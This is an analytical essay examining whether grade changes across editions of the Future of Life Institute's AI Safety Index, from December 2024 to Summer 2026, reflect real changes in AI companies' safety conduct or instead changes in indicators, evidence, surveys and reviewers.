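However, the rebuild probably mattered a lot. Much of what reviewers praised in Anthropic's governance in Summer 2025 was not new, since they had already admired its governance structure in December 2024, and SB 1047 was a bill from that year. The Information Sharing scores also changed by unusually large amounts. Google DeepMind gained 1.87 points and Meta gained 1.00, while Zhipu AI lost 1.17. Only one indicator in that domain carried over, so these changes are differences between scores on two largely different tests.

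A change in the scoring rules also helped OpenAI. In December 2024, FLI lowered a company's Transparency & Communication score by one grade step if the company did not engage with its survey, and OpenAI had refused to take part. In Summer 2025, FLI treated answering the survey as an ordinary indicator, and OpenAI answered. Removing the penalty alone would have added 0.3 or 0.4 points to OpenAI's domain score, or 0.05 to 0.07 to its overall score.

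The gains in Safety Frameworks are better evidence of changed conduct. FLI regrouped the indicators there too, but the domain still covered the same subject, and the scores followed what the companies had done. Meta and xAI had no published framework in December 2024. By Summer 2025, Meta had published one and xAI had a draft, and both companies' scores rose from 0.35 to 1.50. Zhipu AI still had none, and its score fell from 0.35 to 0.

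### Which domains can be compared

The table shows how far each domain's indicators allow a comparison between neighboring editions.

| Domain | December 2024 to Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 to Winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Partly: 4 of 6 kept, 2 added | Yes: same 6 | Yes: same 6 |
| Current Harms | Partly: 5 of 9 kept, 3 added | Partly: 6 of 8 kept, 1 added | Partly: all 7 kept, 2 added |
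| Safety Frameworks | Partly: 8 regrouped into 4 | Yes: same 4 | Yes: same 4 |
| Existential Safety | Mostly: 3 of 4 kept, 1 added | Yes: same 4 | Yes: same 4 |
| Governance & Accountability | No: 2 of 10 kept, whistleblowing expanded, lobbying added | Partly: lobbying removed | Yes: same 4 |
| Information Sharing | No: 1 of 5 kept, 5 added | Partly: all 6 kept, 4 added | Yes: same 10 |

Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety have had the same indicators since Summer 2025. Anthropic's overall score rose by only 0.03 points between the two 2025 editions, because these three domains added 0.23 points to it and the three whose indicators changed subtracted 0.20.

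A change in score doesn't necessarily reflect a change in conduct, even when the indicators stay the same. Between Summer and Winter 2025, all seven companies rose in Risk Assessment, by an average of 0.84 points. Anthropic gained 0.68 even though it had stopped the human trials for which reviewers had singled it out in the summer. In Summer 2026, six of the eight companies also graded in Winter 2025 got a lower letter in the domain. The six indicators were the same throughout, so the changes must come from the companies' conduct, the evidence considered under each indicator, or the reviewers.

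## Changes in the evidence and the company survey

From one edition to the next, FLI has looked at newer models, used different safety benchmarks and received survey answers from different companies. These changes in the evidence can lead reviewers to grade a company differently on the same indicators, even when it has done nothing new. For example, DeepSeek's Current Harms score nearly doubled during 2025, although FLI listed the same DeepSeek model in both editions. The direct credit for answering the survey is small, probably about a tenth of a point of the overall score at most.

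### When FLI stops collecting evidence

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence window | May 14 to November 27, 2024 | March 24 to June 24, 2025 | Until November 8, 2025 | Until June 3, 2026 |
| Time since the previous cut-off | – | 209 days | 137 days | 207 days |
| Time from cut-off to publication | 14 days | 23 days | 24 days | At least 4 weeks |

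The windows are the periods when FLI gathered material, so an older policy still counts if FLI finds it. But a company's actions after the cut-off generally don't count until the next edition.

xAI released Grok 4 shortly before FLI published the Summer 2025 grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) warned that the grades did not reflect this release, or OpenAI's commitment to sign the EU's code of practice. xAI's D in July was therefore based on Grok 3. FLI's criticism that xAI had allowed too little testing of Grok 4 before its release came out in December, about five months late. OpenAI also had to wait until December for any credit for its commitment, and by then FLI had added an indicator for the code.

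The problem was larger in the next edition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), FLI collected its evidence too early to cover GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google DeepMind or Grok 4.1 from xAI. The four highest-ranked companies had all released newer models by the time FLI published their grades. If a company releases a model just after one cut-off and replaces it before the next, FLI may never evaluate that model.

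Companies can also publish policies too late for an edition of the index to count them. Before the November 2025 cut-off, Anthropic promised to publish its whistleblowing policy soon, and FLI listed this promise as progress. FLI could not count the published policy until Summer 2026.

The evidence cut-off is not always obvious to readers. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic's June release of Fable 5 and the US government's order to suspend it, although FLI had stopped collecting evidence on June 3. Reviewers graded the companies after that date, so some may have known about these events.

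The editions are also unevenly spaced. Companies had almost seven months to change their practices before the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 cut-offs, but four and a half months before the Winter 2025 cut-off. DeepSeek gained its 0.65 points in that shorter interval.

### Which models FLI evaluates

Several domains depend on the company's flagship model at the time. FLI listed these models in 2025:

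| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | GPT-5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | GLM-4 | GLM-4.6 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | R1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | Qwen3-Max |

The choice of model may explain one of the declines FLI reported. In Summer 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic for an uplift trial, an experiment measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous, in this case acquire a biological weapon. In Winter 2025, FLI counted the lack of such a trial as a deterioration. But the model evaluated in Summer was an Opus, Anthropic's largest type, while the one evaluated in Winter was a mid-sized Sonnet. A company might reasonably save its most expensive tests for its most capable models. If Claude Opus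 4.5 had come out a few weeks earlier, FLI would probably have evaluated it instead and might have reached a different finding.

### The safety benchmarks

Benchmarks are standard sets of tests that researchers run on many models, and they provide much of the evidence for Current Harms. Two of them, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, have been in every edition. FLI added Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark in Summer 2025 and has kept it since. The tests of how well models resist attacks have changed more:

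- In December 2024, FLI used two public leaderboards, one from the company Scale AI and one from Gray Swan, a firm that runs contests in breaking models' safeguards.
- In Summer 2025, it used a Gray Swan contest for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which people attacked AI agents in simulated high-risk situations, and a test by Cisco that used automated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).
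- In Winter 2025, it replaced both with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. These cover deception, harmful behavior, overconfidence, jailbreak resistance and misuse for bioweapons.
- In Summer 2026, it kept the CAIS benchmarks.

FLI had a good reason for the Winter 2025 change, since it could not repeat the one-off Gray Swan and Cisco tests on newer models, whereas CAIS could run its benchmarks on the latest ones. The change should make future editions easier to compare, but it prevents a like-for-like comparison of the two 2025 editions.

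DeepSeek's scores show how much a change in the evidence might matter. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that DeepSeek's model had particularly high failure rates in adversarial testing, and told the company to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability before next release". FLI then dropped both adversarial tests. In Winter 2025, FLI still listed R1 as DeepSeek's flagship, but the company's Current Harms score rose from 0.85 to 1.67. Of the seven companies graded in both editions, only DeepSeek scored higher in this domain the second time, and the average score fell by 0.35 points.

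The new benchmarks probably caused at least part of DeepSeek's gain in Current Harms, since a single indicator now measured jailbreak resistance along with several other things. Reviewers praised Chinese companies for following national watermarking rules, and DeepSeek may have updated R1 without changing the model's name, so these may also have contributed. The gain added about 0.14 points to DeepSeek's overall score, roughly a fifth of its total rise.

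OpenAI's earlier jump in the same domain, from 1.68 to 3.00, is harder to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's first edition, reviewers found OpenAI's models particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. By Summer 2025, FLI had replaced both leaderboards, OpenAI had a new flagship model, and reviewers praised its improved robustness. OpenAI may well have made its models more robust, but because the model and the tests both changed, the scores can't show by how much. The first edition also had no jailbreak data for xAI or Zhipu AI, so reviewers had less evidence for grading those two companies.

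### What the survey asks and who answers it

The survey lets companies tell FLI about practices they haven't made public. The first survey had 85 questions in seven categories, including cybersecurity and existential safety. In Summer 2025, FLI cut it to 34 questions, focusing on whistleblowing, outside testing before release, companies' internal use of their models, and safety practices and teams. It reused these questions in Winter 2025. The Winter 2025 report's table of contents lists 16 of the 34 under whistleblowing.

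The Summer 2026 survey had 35 questions and was mostly the same as before. FLI's main change was to ask companies about their relationships with outside evaluators, including financial ties, governance ties and whether an evaluator depends on the company for business.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pointed to public material | No | Yes | Yes |
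| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Pointed to public material | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Pointed to public material | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |
| Total answering | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Only Zhipu AI has answered the survey every time, and it has never scored above a D overall, so answering is not enough to earn a good grade.

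FLI's publicity makes the growth in participation look steadier than it was. Cumming announced in December 2025 that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time", but OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had all answered before. Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that more than half the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. He was right about the long-term trend, but the number had not grown since the previous edition, because Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped.

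### How answering affects a grade

The most direct effect is that FLI rewards participation itself. When it used the one-step penalty in December 2024, it advised reviewers not to consider participation in their own grading, so that a company would not lose points twice.

FLI describes the penalty without naming the companies that received it. OpenAI fits the description because it declined to take part, while xAI and Zhipu AI do not. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are unclear cases because they replied to FLI, but only by pointing to material they had already published. If FLI penalized them, the end of the penalty accounts for a small part of their gains in Summer 2025, even though none of them answered the survey that time either.

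Since Summer 2025, participation in the survey has been an indicator in the Information Sharing domain. If the domain's indicators count equally, getting an A+ rather than an F for participation added about 0.12 points to the overall score in Summer 2025, when the domain had six indicators. Since Winter 2025 it has had ten, so the difference is about 0.07 points, the same as for the Superintelligence Statement. This is usually too little to change a letter grade, but OpenAI's C+ in Winter 2025 probably depended on it, because its score of 2.31 was only 0.01 above the boundary.

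Answering the survey can also raise a grade by revealing practices that already existed. In 2024, Zhipu AI told FLI that it used watermarks, which it did not seem to document on its website. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind shared details of its whistleblowing policy, and FLI listed this as an improvement in the company's "governance and accountability mechanisms". But telling FLI about a policy doesn't give employees any new protection.

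This effect is probably strongest in Governance & Accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. It is also mostly one-time. A company that answers the same questions in two editions revealed its existing practices in the first, so a better answer in the second is stronger evidence that its practices have changed.

However, answering honestly can hurt a company. In Summer 2026, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. It said that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) criticized this gap and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before using models widely inside the company. Other companies may do the same without saying so. FLI also criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying their outside evaluators, a kind of arrangement that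 the new survey questions covered. Some of the lower Risk Assessment grades in Summer 2026 could therefore reflect better information about old practices. OpenAI still came first in the domain, so its openness can't have hurt its grade much.

If answering the survey had a large effect, companies that started answering should have gained more than the others. The table shows the average change in overall score for each group. A company counts as participating only if it answered the survey.

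| Survey participation | December 2024 to Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 to Winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started answering | +0.78 (OpenAI) | +0.18 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | +0.22 (Meta) |
| Answered both times | About 0 (xAI, Zhipu AI) | +0.22 (OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai) | −0.09 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai) |
| Answered neither time | +0.38 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta) | +0.35 (Meta, DeepSeek) | −0.33 (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud) |
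| Stopped answering | – | – | −0.52 (xAI) |

Companies that started answering the survey did best in the first and last comparisons but worst in the middle one. The groups are tiny and other things changed at the same time, so this is weak evidence about whether answering affects grades. DeepSeek never answered the survey, yet it gained 0.65 points and then lost 0.55, so large changes can have other causes.

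### Evidence from other organizations

FLI takes some of its evidence from outside research, and its use of that research has changed even where the indicators stayed the same. In Summer 2025, FLI imported SaferAI's assessment of each company's safety framework, and said its panel's scores differed from SaferAI's because the panel weighted the parts differently. In Winter 2025, FLI used SaferAI's list of indicators but left all the scoring to its own reviewers. For Summer 2026, SaferAI also gave FLI the evidence behind its ratings.

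Safety Frameworks scores rose by an average of 0.51 points between the two 2025 editions, and none fell. Some companies had improved their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation and misalignment, and its score rose by 0.95. But xAI turned its draft into a formal framework and its score stayed at 1.50, while DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 0.55 although it had no published framework either time. Reviewers who relied less on SaferAI's judgments may have graded more generously. FLI also gave reviewers new background on Chinese regulation in the second edition, which may have raised DeepSeek's score.

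The evidence on safety research changed as well. FLI took much of it from AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks what AI companies publish. From Winter 2025, FLI added research that the site had missed, including work from companies it didn't cover. This made the evidence more complete, but a company could now get credit for research that FLI would previously have overlooked.

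### The limitations FLI acknowledges

FLI is fairly candid about the weaknesses of its evidence. In all three reports since Summer 2025, it says that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practices. It can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It leaves out some important practices, such as protecting models from theft, because companies rarely publish enough about them. It also says that by focusing on documents, it may undervalue a company's safety culture.

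The first two problems matter most for changes over time. A company's apparent safety can rise or fall with how much it discloses, even if its conduct hasn't changed. FLI cannot check a company's survey answers against what happens inside the company.

FLI has also acknowledged problems that affect particular companies or domains. In Summer 2025, it called its method "rather Western-centric" and said language barriers might have affected its assessment of Chinese sources. It responded by adding the notes on Chinese regulation to the next edition. In Summer 2026, it said the Current Harms domain probably understates harm, because benchmarks and documented incidents miss effects such as users' loss of independent thinking. FLI advised treating benchmark performance "as a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". One reviewer had warned in Winter 2025 that companies sometimes game the benchmarks,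 which would let a score rise without the model becoming safer.

None of the three lists of limitations covers comparisons between editions. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute told readers to treat the results as "one input among many". It left this advice out of the limitations in the next two reports, while putting more emphasis on following companies over time.

### Reissued reports

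FLI has reissued at least two of its reports. The original 2024 report said that "Meta and Meta" offset their carbon footprints. In May 2025, FLI corrected this to Anthropic and Meta and added a missing heading to the table of contents. It did not change the scorecard or the December 2024 date on the cover.

FLI reissued the Winter 2025 report on December 13, eleven days after publication. The cover is dated only "December 2025", so readers can't tell from it which version they have. The overall scores in the reissued report match those on FLI's web page for the edition.

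Reissues could matter more if FLI found a mistake in a grading sheet after publication. Correcting the sheet would not correct the grade unless reviewers looked at the evidence again, so the company's grade might change in the next edition simply because the reviewers had the right information.

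## Changes in the review panel and its strictness

Eleven people have graded companies for the index, and only four took part in every edition. A grade can therefore change because different people award it, or because the same people come to expect more. Outsiders can't measure either effect directly, but the published scores and grading sheets suggest that stricter grading explains a good part of the fall in Risk Assessment grades in Summer 2026.

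### Who graded each edition

| Reviewer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David Krueger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tegan Maharaj | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sneha Revanur | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jessica Newman | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | – | – | – |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Yes | – | – | – |
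| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sharon Li | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Yi Zeng | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Robert Trager | – | – | – | Yes |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The four permanent members are Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Krueger and Maharaj, machine learning researchers in Montreal; and Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. In Summer 2026, Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, replaced Hadfield-Menell, who does technical research at MIT, and Newman, who works on AI governance at Berkeley.

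In its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute called the panel "largely unchanged", which is fair by headcount because six of the seven reviewers had also graded the previous edition. But not every reviewer grades every domain, so turnover can be larger within a domain than across the whole panel.

For the first edition, the Future of Life Institute picked one group of reviewers for Existential Safety Strategy and another for Current Harms, and invited all reviewers to grade the other four domains. Each domain had at least four graders. Since then, reviewers have graded the domains that match their expertise.

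FLI does not publish who graded which domain, but the Winter 2025 scores suggest how many panelists graded some domains. Each letter grade is worth a multiple of 0.1, so an average of three grades, rounded to two decimals, must end in 0, 3 or 7. All eight Current Harms scores end in one of those digits. A larger group would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so probably only three of the eight panelists graded that domain. In Governance & Accountability, all eight scores end in an even digit, which suggests five graders.

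If one of a domain's three graders leaves, a third of that domain's panel changes, but the published list shows only one departure among eight people. FLI could also move a returning reviewer to a different domain without changing the list.

### How replacing reviewers can move a grade

Suppose seven reviewers grade one company in one domain. They give it one B, two B-s, three Cs and one C-, which average 2.30, a C+. Before the next edition, the reviewer who gave the B and one who gave a B- leave the panel. Their replacements look at the same evidence and give a C+ and a D+. The other five repeat their earlier grades. The new average is 2.00, a C.

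The company has lost a full grade step, although it did nothing differently and no reviewer changed their mind. If *k* of *n* graders leave and the same number join, the effect is:

change in domain score = (*k* ÷ *n*) × (newcomers' average grade − leavers' average grade)

In the example, the new reviewers' grades average 1.80 and the departing reviewers' grades average 2.85, so the domain score changes by 2/7 × −1.05, or −0.30. The company's overall score falls by 0.05 points if only this domain is affected, and by 0.30 if the new reviewers are equally strict in all six domains.

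Replacing one grader can change the score more when the group is smaller. With three graders, a replacement has the same effect if the newcomer's grade is 0.9 points lower, about the difference between a B and a C. The formula assumes that the number of graders stays the same, but FLI's panel has changed size every time, and a score can also move because a generous or strict reviewer leaves without being replaced.

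The invented reviewers disagree by amounts that seem realistic. In Governance & Accountability in Summer 2026, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. A reviewer who gives a company slight credit for having no reported incidents will grade it higher than one who doesn't.

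A new reviewer may also be stricter with some companies than with others. For example, Zeng works in Beijing and may read the evidence on Chinese companies differently from the rest of the panel.

### Why the same reviewer may become stricter

FLI asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards, so in principle a company that keeps doing the same thing should keep its grade. But some of the standards depend on how advanced AI is at the time. The Risk Assessment scale that the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers in Winter 2025 read roughly as follows:

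- A: Comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and no potential for serious harm.
- B: Robust tests with limited outside review, and serious harms well controlled.
- C: Partial tests with little outside input, and serious harms mostly controlled.
- D: Fragmented tests with no outside review, and serious harms poorly controlled.
- F: No credible assessment, and serious harm uncontrolled.

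The state of the art advances, so a company that repeats last year's tests can drop below an A. Whether serious harms are "well controlled" also depends on how much harm a model could do. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that its latest models had solved nearly all of one common type of hacking exercise. Those exercises can no longer show how much more capable the next model is, so a reviewer who gives them less credit than before is applying the standard correctly.

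FLI worded this scale differently in December 2024. Anthropic's and OpenAI's B grades from Winter 2025 fit the newer wording better.

Reviewers may also have grown more worried. On the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 web page, Krueger called companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous", and Russell said the capabilities race had become more extreme. But Russell was already critical a year earlier, when he told the institute that some companies were making token efforts and "none are doing enough". Most of his later criticism is also about the companies' conduct, specifically their retreat from commitments. A harsher comment is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer's standards have changed.

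### The common shift

If reviewers become stricter with every company, all the scores should fall together. The common shift, the average change in overall score across companies graded in both editions, gives a rough idea of such effects. It was +0.32 points in Summer 2025, +0.24 in Winter 2025 and −0.16 in Summer 2026.

Subtracting the common shift from a company's change shows how the company moved compared with the others:

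| Company | December 2024 to Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 to Winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | +0.32 | +0.24 | −0.16 |
| Anthropic | +0.19 | −0.21 | +0.15 |
| OpenAI | +0.46 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Meta | +0.09 | −0.20 | +0.38 |
| xAI | +0.16 | −0.30 | −0.36 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | −0.81 | +0.26 | −0.08 |
| DeepSeek | – | +0.41 | −0.39 |
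| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | +0.05 |

The subtraction removes anything that raised or lowered all the scores equally, whether a stricter panel or an easier set of indicators. For example, Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.21 points in Summer 2025, but most other companies gained more, so its score fell relative to the group. This fits FLI's headline about the company falling behind.

But the subtraction also removes real changes that companies share. If every company had cut its safety testing by the same amount, the adjusted figures would show no decline. This is a serious problem for Summer 2026, when reviewers criticized four of the eight companies for weakening the same kind of pledge.

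Because there are so few companies, one or two can also distort the average. xAI and DeepSeek account for most of the points lost in Summer 2026, and without them the common shift would have been only −0.04. Anthropic's adjusted gain would shrink from 0.15 to 0.03, and Alibaba Cloud's small gain would become a small loss. Zhipu AI's fall similarly pulled down the average in Summer 2025. The other five companies gained 0.48 points on average, so Anthropic's gain of 0.51 was close to the average for that group.

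Scores also can't go below zero. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both scored 0.00 in Existential Safety in Winter 2025, so a stricter panel could not have lowered their scores.

The overall shift can also hide differences between domains. For Summer 2026, the published letters limit the common shift in each domain to a range:

| Domain | Common shift, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | −0.73 to −0.23 |
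| Governance & Accountability | −0.56 to −0.10 |
| Information Sharing | −0.45 to −0.12 |
| Safety Frameworks | −0.21 to +0.16 |
| Current Harms | −0.10 to +0.25 |
| Existential Safety | −0.10 to +0.47 |

The average fell in three domains and may have risen in the other three, which is evidence against the whole panel having become stricter about everything. If growing alarm about advanced AI had made reviewers harsher, the effect would most likely appear in the Existential Safety grades. Five companies had little room to fall in that domain, but the three leaders could have fallen. Two of them received a higher letter grade, and the third kept its D.

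The Winter 2025 panel wasn't uniformly lenient either, since the average score rose in Risk Assessment but fell in Current Harms.

### The fall in Risk Assessment grades

Risk Assessment had the same six indicators in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, yet six of the eight companies got a lower letter.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score since Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
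| Anthropic | C+ | B (3.18) | C+ | −0.88 to −0.48 |
| OpenAI | C | B (3.00) | C+ | −0.70 to −0.30 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ (2.68) | C+ | −0.38 to +0.02 |
| Z.ai | F | D+ (1.50) | F | −1.50 to −0.80 |
| Meta | D | D (1.18) | D+ | +0.12 to +0.52 |
| xAI | F | D (1.18) | D- | −0.48 to −0.18 |
| DeepSeek | F | D (1.00) | F | −1.00 to −0.30 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D (1.00) | F | −1.00 to −0.30 |

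None of the seven companies graded in Summer 2025 had a lower letter grade a year later, and four had a higher one. The Winter 2025 grades were unusually high. This pattern is better explained by generous Winter 2025 reviewers in this domain than by companies steadily neglecting their testing.

Turnover alone is unlikely to explain the fall if most of the panel graded the domain. If all eight reviewers graded it in Winter 2025 and all seven in Summer 2026, six of them graded it both times. Assuming those six didn't change their grades, the two who left must have given Z.ai about an A- on average for its score to fall from 1.50 to below 0.70. That is unlikely, because Z.ai had published no details of any tests for dangerous abilities. Turnover is a more plausible explanation if fewer people graded the domain. If there were only four graders and two were replaced, the newcomers' grades for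 Z.ai would have needed to average at least 1.6 points lower than those of the reviewers they replaced.

The evidence for stricter grading is strongest for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. In Winter 2025, FLI's researchers entered "Not Mentioned" for both companies under all six indicators. The scale called for an F if there was no credible assessment, but reviewers gave each company a D on average. In Summer 2026, both companies again had "Not Mentioned" under all three internal testing indicators, and their grades were F. The companies had shown reviewers almost nothing in either edition, so worse conduct is a poor explanation for the lower grades.

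The criticisms of the leading companies also changed less than their grades did. In both editions, FLI reported that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, and that no company in Winter 2025, and almost none in Summer 2026, had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. FLI criticized OpenAI in Summer 2026 for late outside testing, but the Winter 2025 grading sheet had described the same practice for GPT-5, and reviewers had still given OpenAI a B. One reviewer in Summer 2026 complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including the lack of data on whether its model could do AI research. The same data had been missing in Winter 2025.

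Changes in the evidence probably explain some of the fall too, and xAI is the clearest case. In Winter 2025, reviewers knew from xAI's survey answers that it had given outside testers more than five weeks of access to a version of its model without safeguards. xAI didn't answer the next survey, so its D- may reflect missing information about outside testing more than a change in the testing itself.

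The grading sheet also grew in Summer 2026, although the list of indicators did not. FLI added a separate row for tests of whether a model can manipulate people, which makes a missing test easier to notice. OpenAI and Meta had no entries in that row, and FLI mentioned the gap when it explained Meta's grade.

Worse conduct is harder to find in the sheets. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both described extensive testing of their newer models, and Meta disclosed far more than before. The best candidate for worse conduct is a change in how Anthropic decides whether a model could do dangerous amounts of AI research on its own. It used sets of research and programming tasks to decide this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, it still ran such tasks but based the decision instead on the trend in its models' overall capabilities and on the judgment of the officer responsible for its safety framework.

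A reviewer could reasonably see this as a step backward, because outsiders can't check an officer's judgment the way they can check a test result. But one reviewer praised Anthropic's tests in this area, so it is unclear how much the change hurt the company's grade. Anthropic had also run uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6, the model before the one FLI evaluated, which makes a general decline in its testing less likely.

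Stricter grading probably accounts for most of the fall at DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud and for part of it at OpenAI. The missing survey probably matters most for xAI. For Anthropic and Z.ai, the published evidence doesn't strongly favor any one explanation.

### What confidential grades would reveal

Six reviewers served in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. With access to their individual grades, we could check whether those who graded Risk Assessment both times gave lower grades the second time. If they didn't, the fall must have come from changes in who graded the domain.

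Even then, a lower grade from a returning reviewer could mean either that the reviewer had become stricter or that the company had become worse. One way to tell these apart would be to have reviewers regrade old evidence.

FLI said in Summer 2025 that it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment". This concern is reasonable, because the panelists work in a small field, and some may need access to a company's models for their research or hope to see their students hired there. A reviewer might hesitate to give such a company an F if the grade were published under their name.

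The protection is incomplete because a published average can reveal individual grades at the extremes. DeepSeek's score of 0.00 in Existential Safety in Winter 2025 means everyone who graded the company in that domain gave it an F. In domains with only three graders, a company might be able to guess who gave which grade even if the grades were published anonymously.

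## Changes in what the companies did

Companies have raised their grades by doing something new, such as publishing a first safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. But four companies weakened their pledges to pause development, and their Safety Frameworks grades still rose in the first edition that covered the change. The most likely reason is that reviewers give more weight to how complete a framework is than to how firmly it binds the company.

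### A test for crediting a grade change to conduct

A grade change is good evidence of a conduct change if it meets five conditions:

- The company did something that outsiders can document and date, such as publishing a policy.
- The evidence windows allowed FLI to count the act in the later edition but not in the earlier one.
- The act bears on an indicator that was in both editions.
- The domain grade moved in the direction that the act would lead you to expect.
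- Rivals' grades in that domain did not move the same way, unless those companies had done something similar.

The last condition rules out the most cases. New benchmarks or stricter reviewers tend to affect several companies' grades at once, so a company whose grade moves with the others may not have done anything differently.

Like subtracting the common shift, the test will miss real changes that all the companies share, so failing it means only that the grade can't show whether conduct changed. Passing doesn't prove that conduct changed, because a company's grade can also move alone when one reviewer changes their mind about the company.

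### The first frameworks from Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI rose from 0.35 to 1.50 (a D+) in Safety Frameworks in Summer 2025, after Meta wrote its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, and xAI drafted its first, the Risk Management Framework. Zhipu AI, which had also scored 0.35, still had no framework and fell to 0. The Future of Life Institute told Zhipu AI to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul.

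In its early framework, Meta firmly committed not to release a model that reached its "High" danger threshold and to stop developing one that reached "Critical". In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the framework relatively comprehensive, but thought that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high and left it unclear who would make the decisions. On August 20, 2025, xAI replaced its draft framework with a formal version that has numerical thresholds. FLI found that this version covers few risks and doesn't explain what xAI will do when a model crosses a threshold. A D+ seems about right for these frameworks.

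The rises meet the first four conditions, although FLI had regrouped the domain's eight indicators into four. Whether they meet the fifth is less clear, because Anthropic gained 0.48 points in the domain and OpenAI 1.10. But both companies had revised their own frameworks that spring, so they had done something similar.

Zhipu AI is the better comparison. The gap between it and the other two companies grew from zero to 1.50 points in one edition, and most of this probably reflects differences in conduct. The new frameworks added about 0.19 points to each company's overall score, which was nearly half of Meta's total gain that summer.

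FLI gave Meta credit for the same step twice. In the Winter 2025 edition, it listed as progress that Meta had "formalized and published" its framework, although Meta had first done so before the previous edition. Meta had issued version 1.1 of the framework on July 14, but its grade stayed at D+.

### Anthropic's whistleblowing policy

Anthropic's Governance & Accountability grade in Summer 2026 meets the test more clearly. The company published its whistleblowing policy between the two cut-offs, and the domain's indicators, most of which concern whistleblowing, stayed the same. Anthropic's score rose from 2.82 to at least 3.00, while the average for the eight companies graded in both editions fell by at least 0.10.

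Meta was the only other company whose letter grade rose in this domain. It went from D to D+ after answering FLI's survey for the first time and sharing details of its policy, which may already have been in place. FLI also reported that Meta's policy was better than its record, because the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy earlier, and its grade fell from C+ to C. Reviewers found that OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers did not match the policy. Publishing a policy can raise a company's grade once, but after that the grade also depends on whether the company follows it.

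### Two setbacks at Anthropic

FLI recorded two setbacks at Anthropic in Winter 2025. The company had not run a human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment, and it had begun training on users' conversations by default. Its Risk Assessment grade rose from C+ to B and its Current Harms grade fell from B- to C+, but neither grade change passes the test.

The missing trial is relevant to an indicator that was in both editions, but Anthropic's grade rose by 0.68 points, when a missing trial would be expected to lower it. The rise was general, with the other six companies gaining 0.87 points on average.

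Anthropic gained slightly less than the others, and its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.30 points to 0.18. The missing trial may be the reason, but reviewers must have either penalized it lightly or seen improvements elsewhere. If all six indicators had equal weight, going from an A to an F on uplift trials would have lowered Anthropic's score by 0.67 points, yet its gain was only 0.19 points below the others' average. Some reviewers may have thought the earlier trial on Claude Opus 4 was still informative about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

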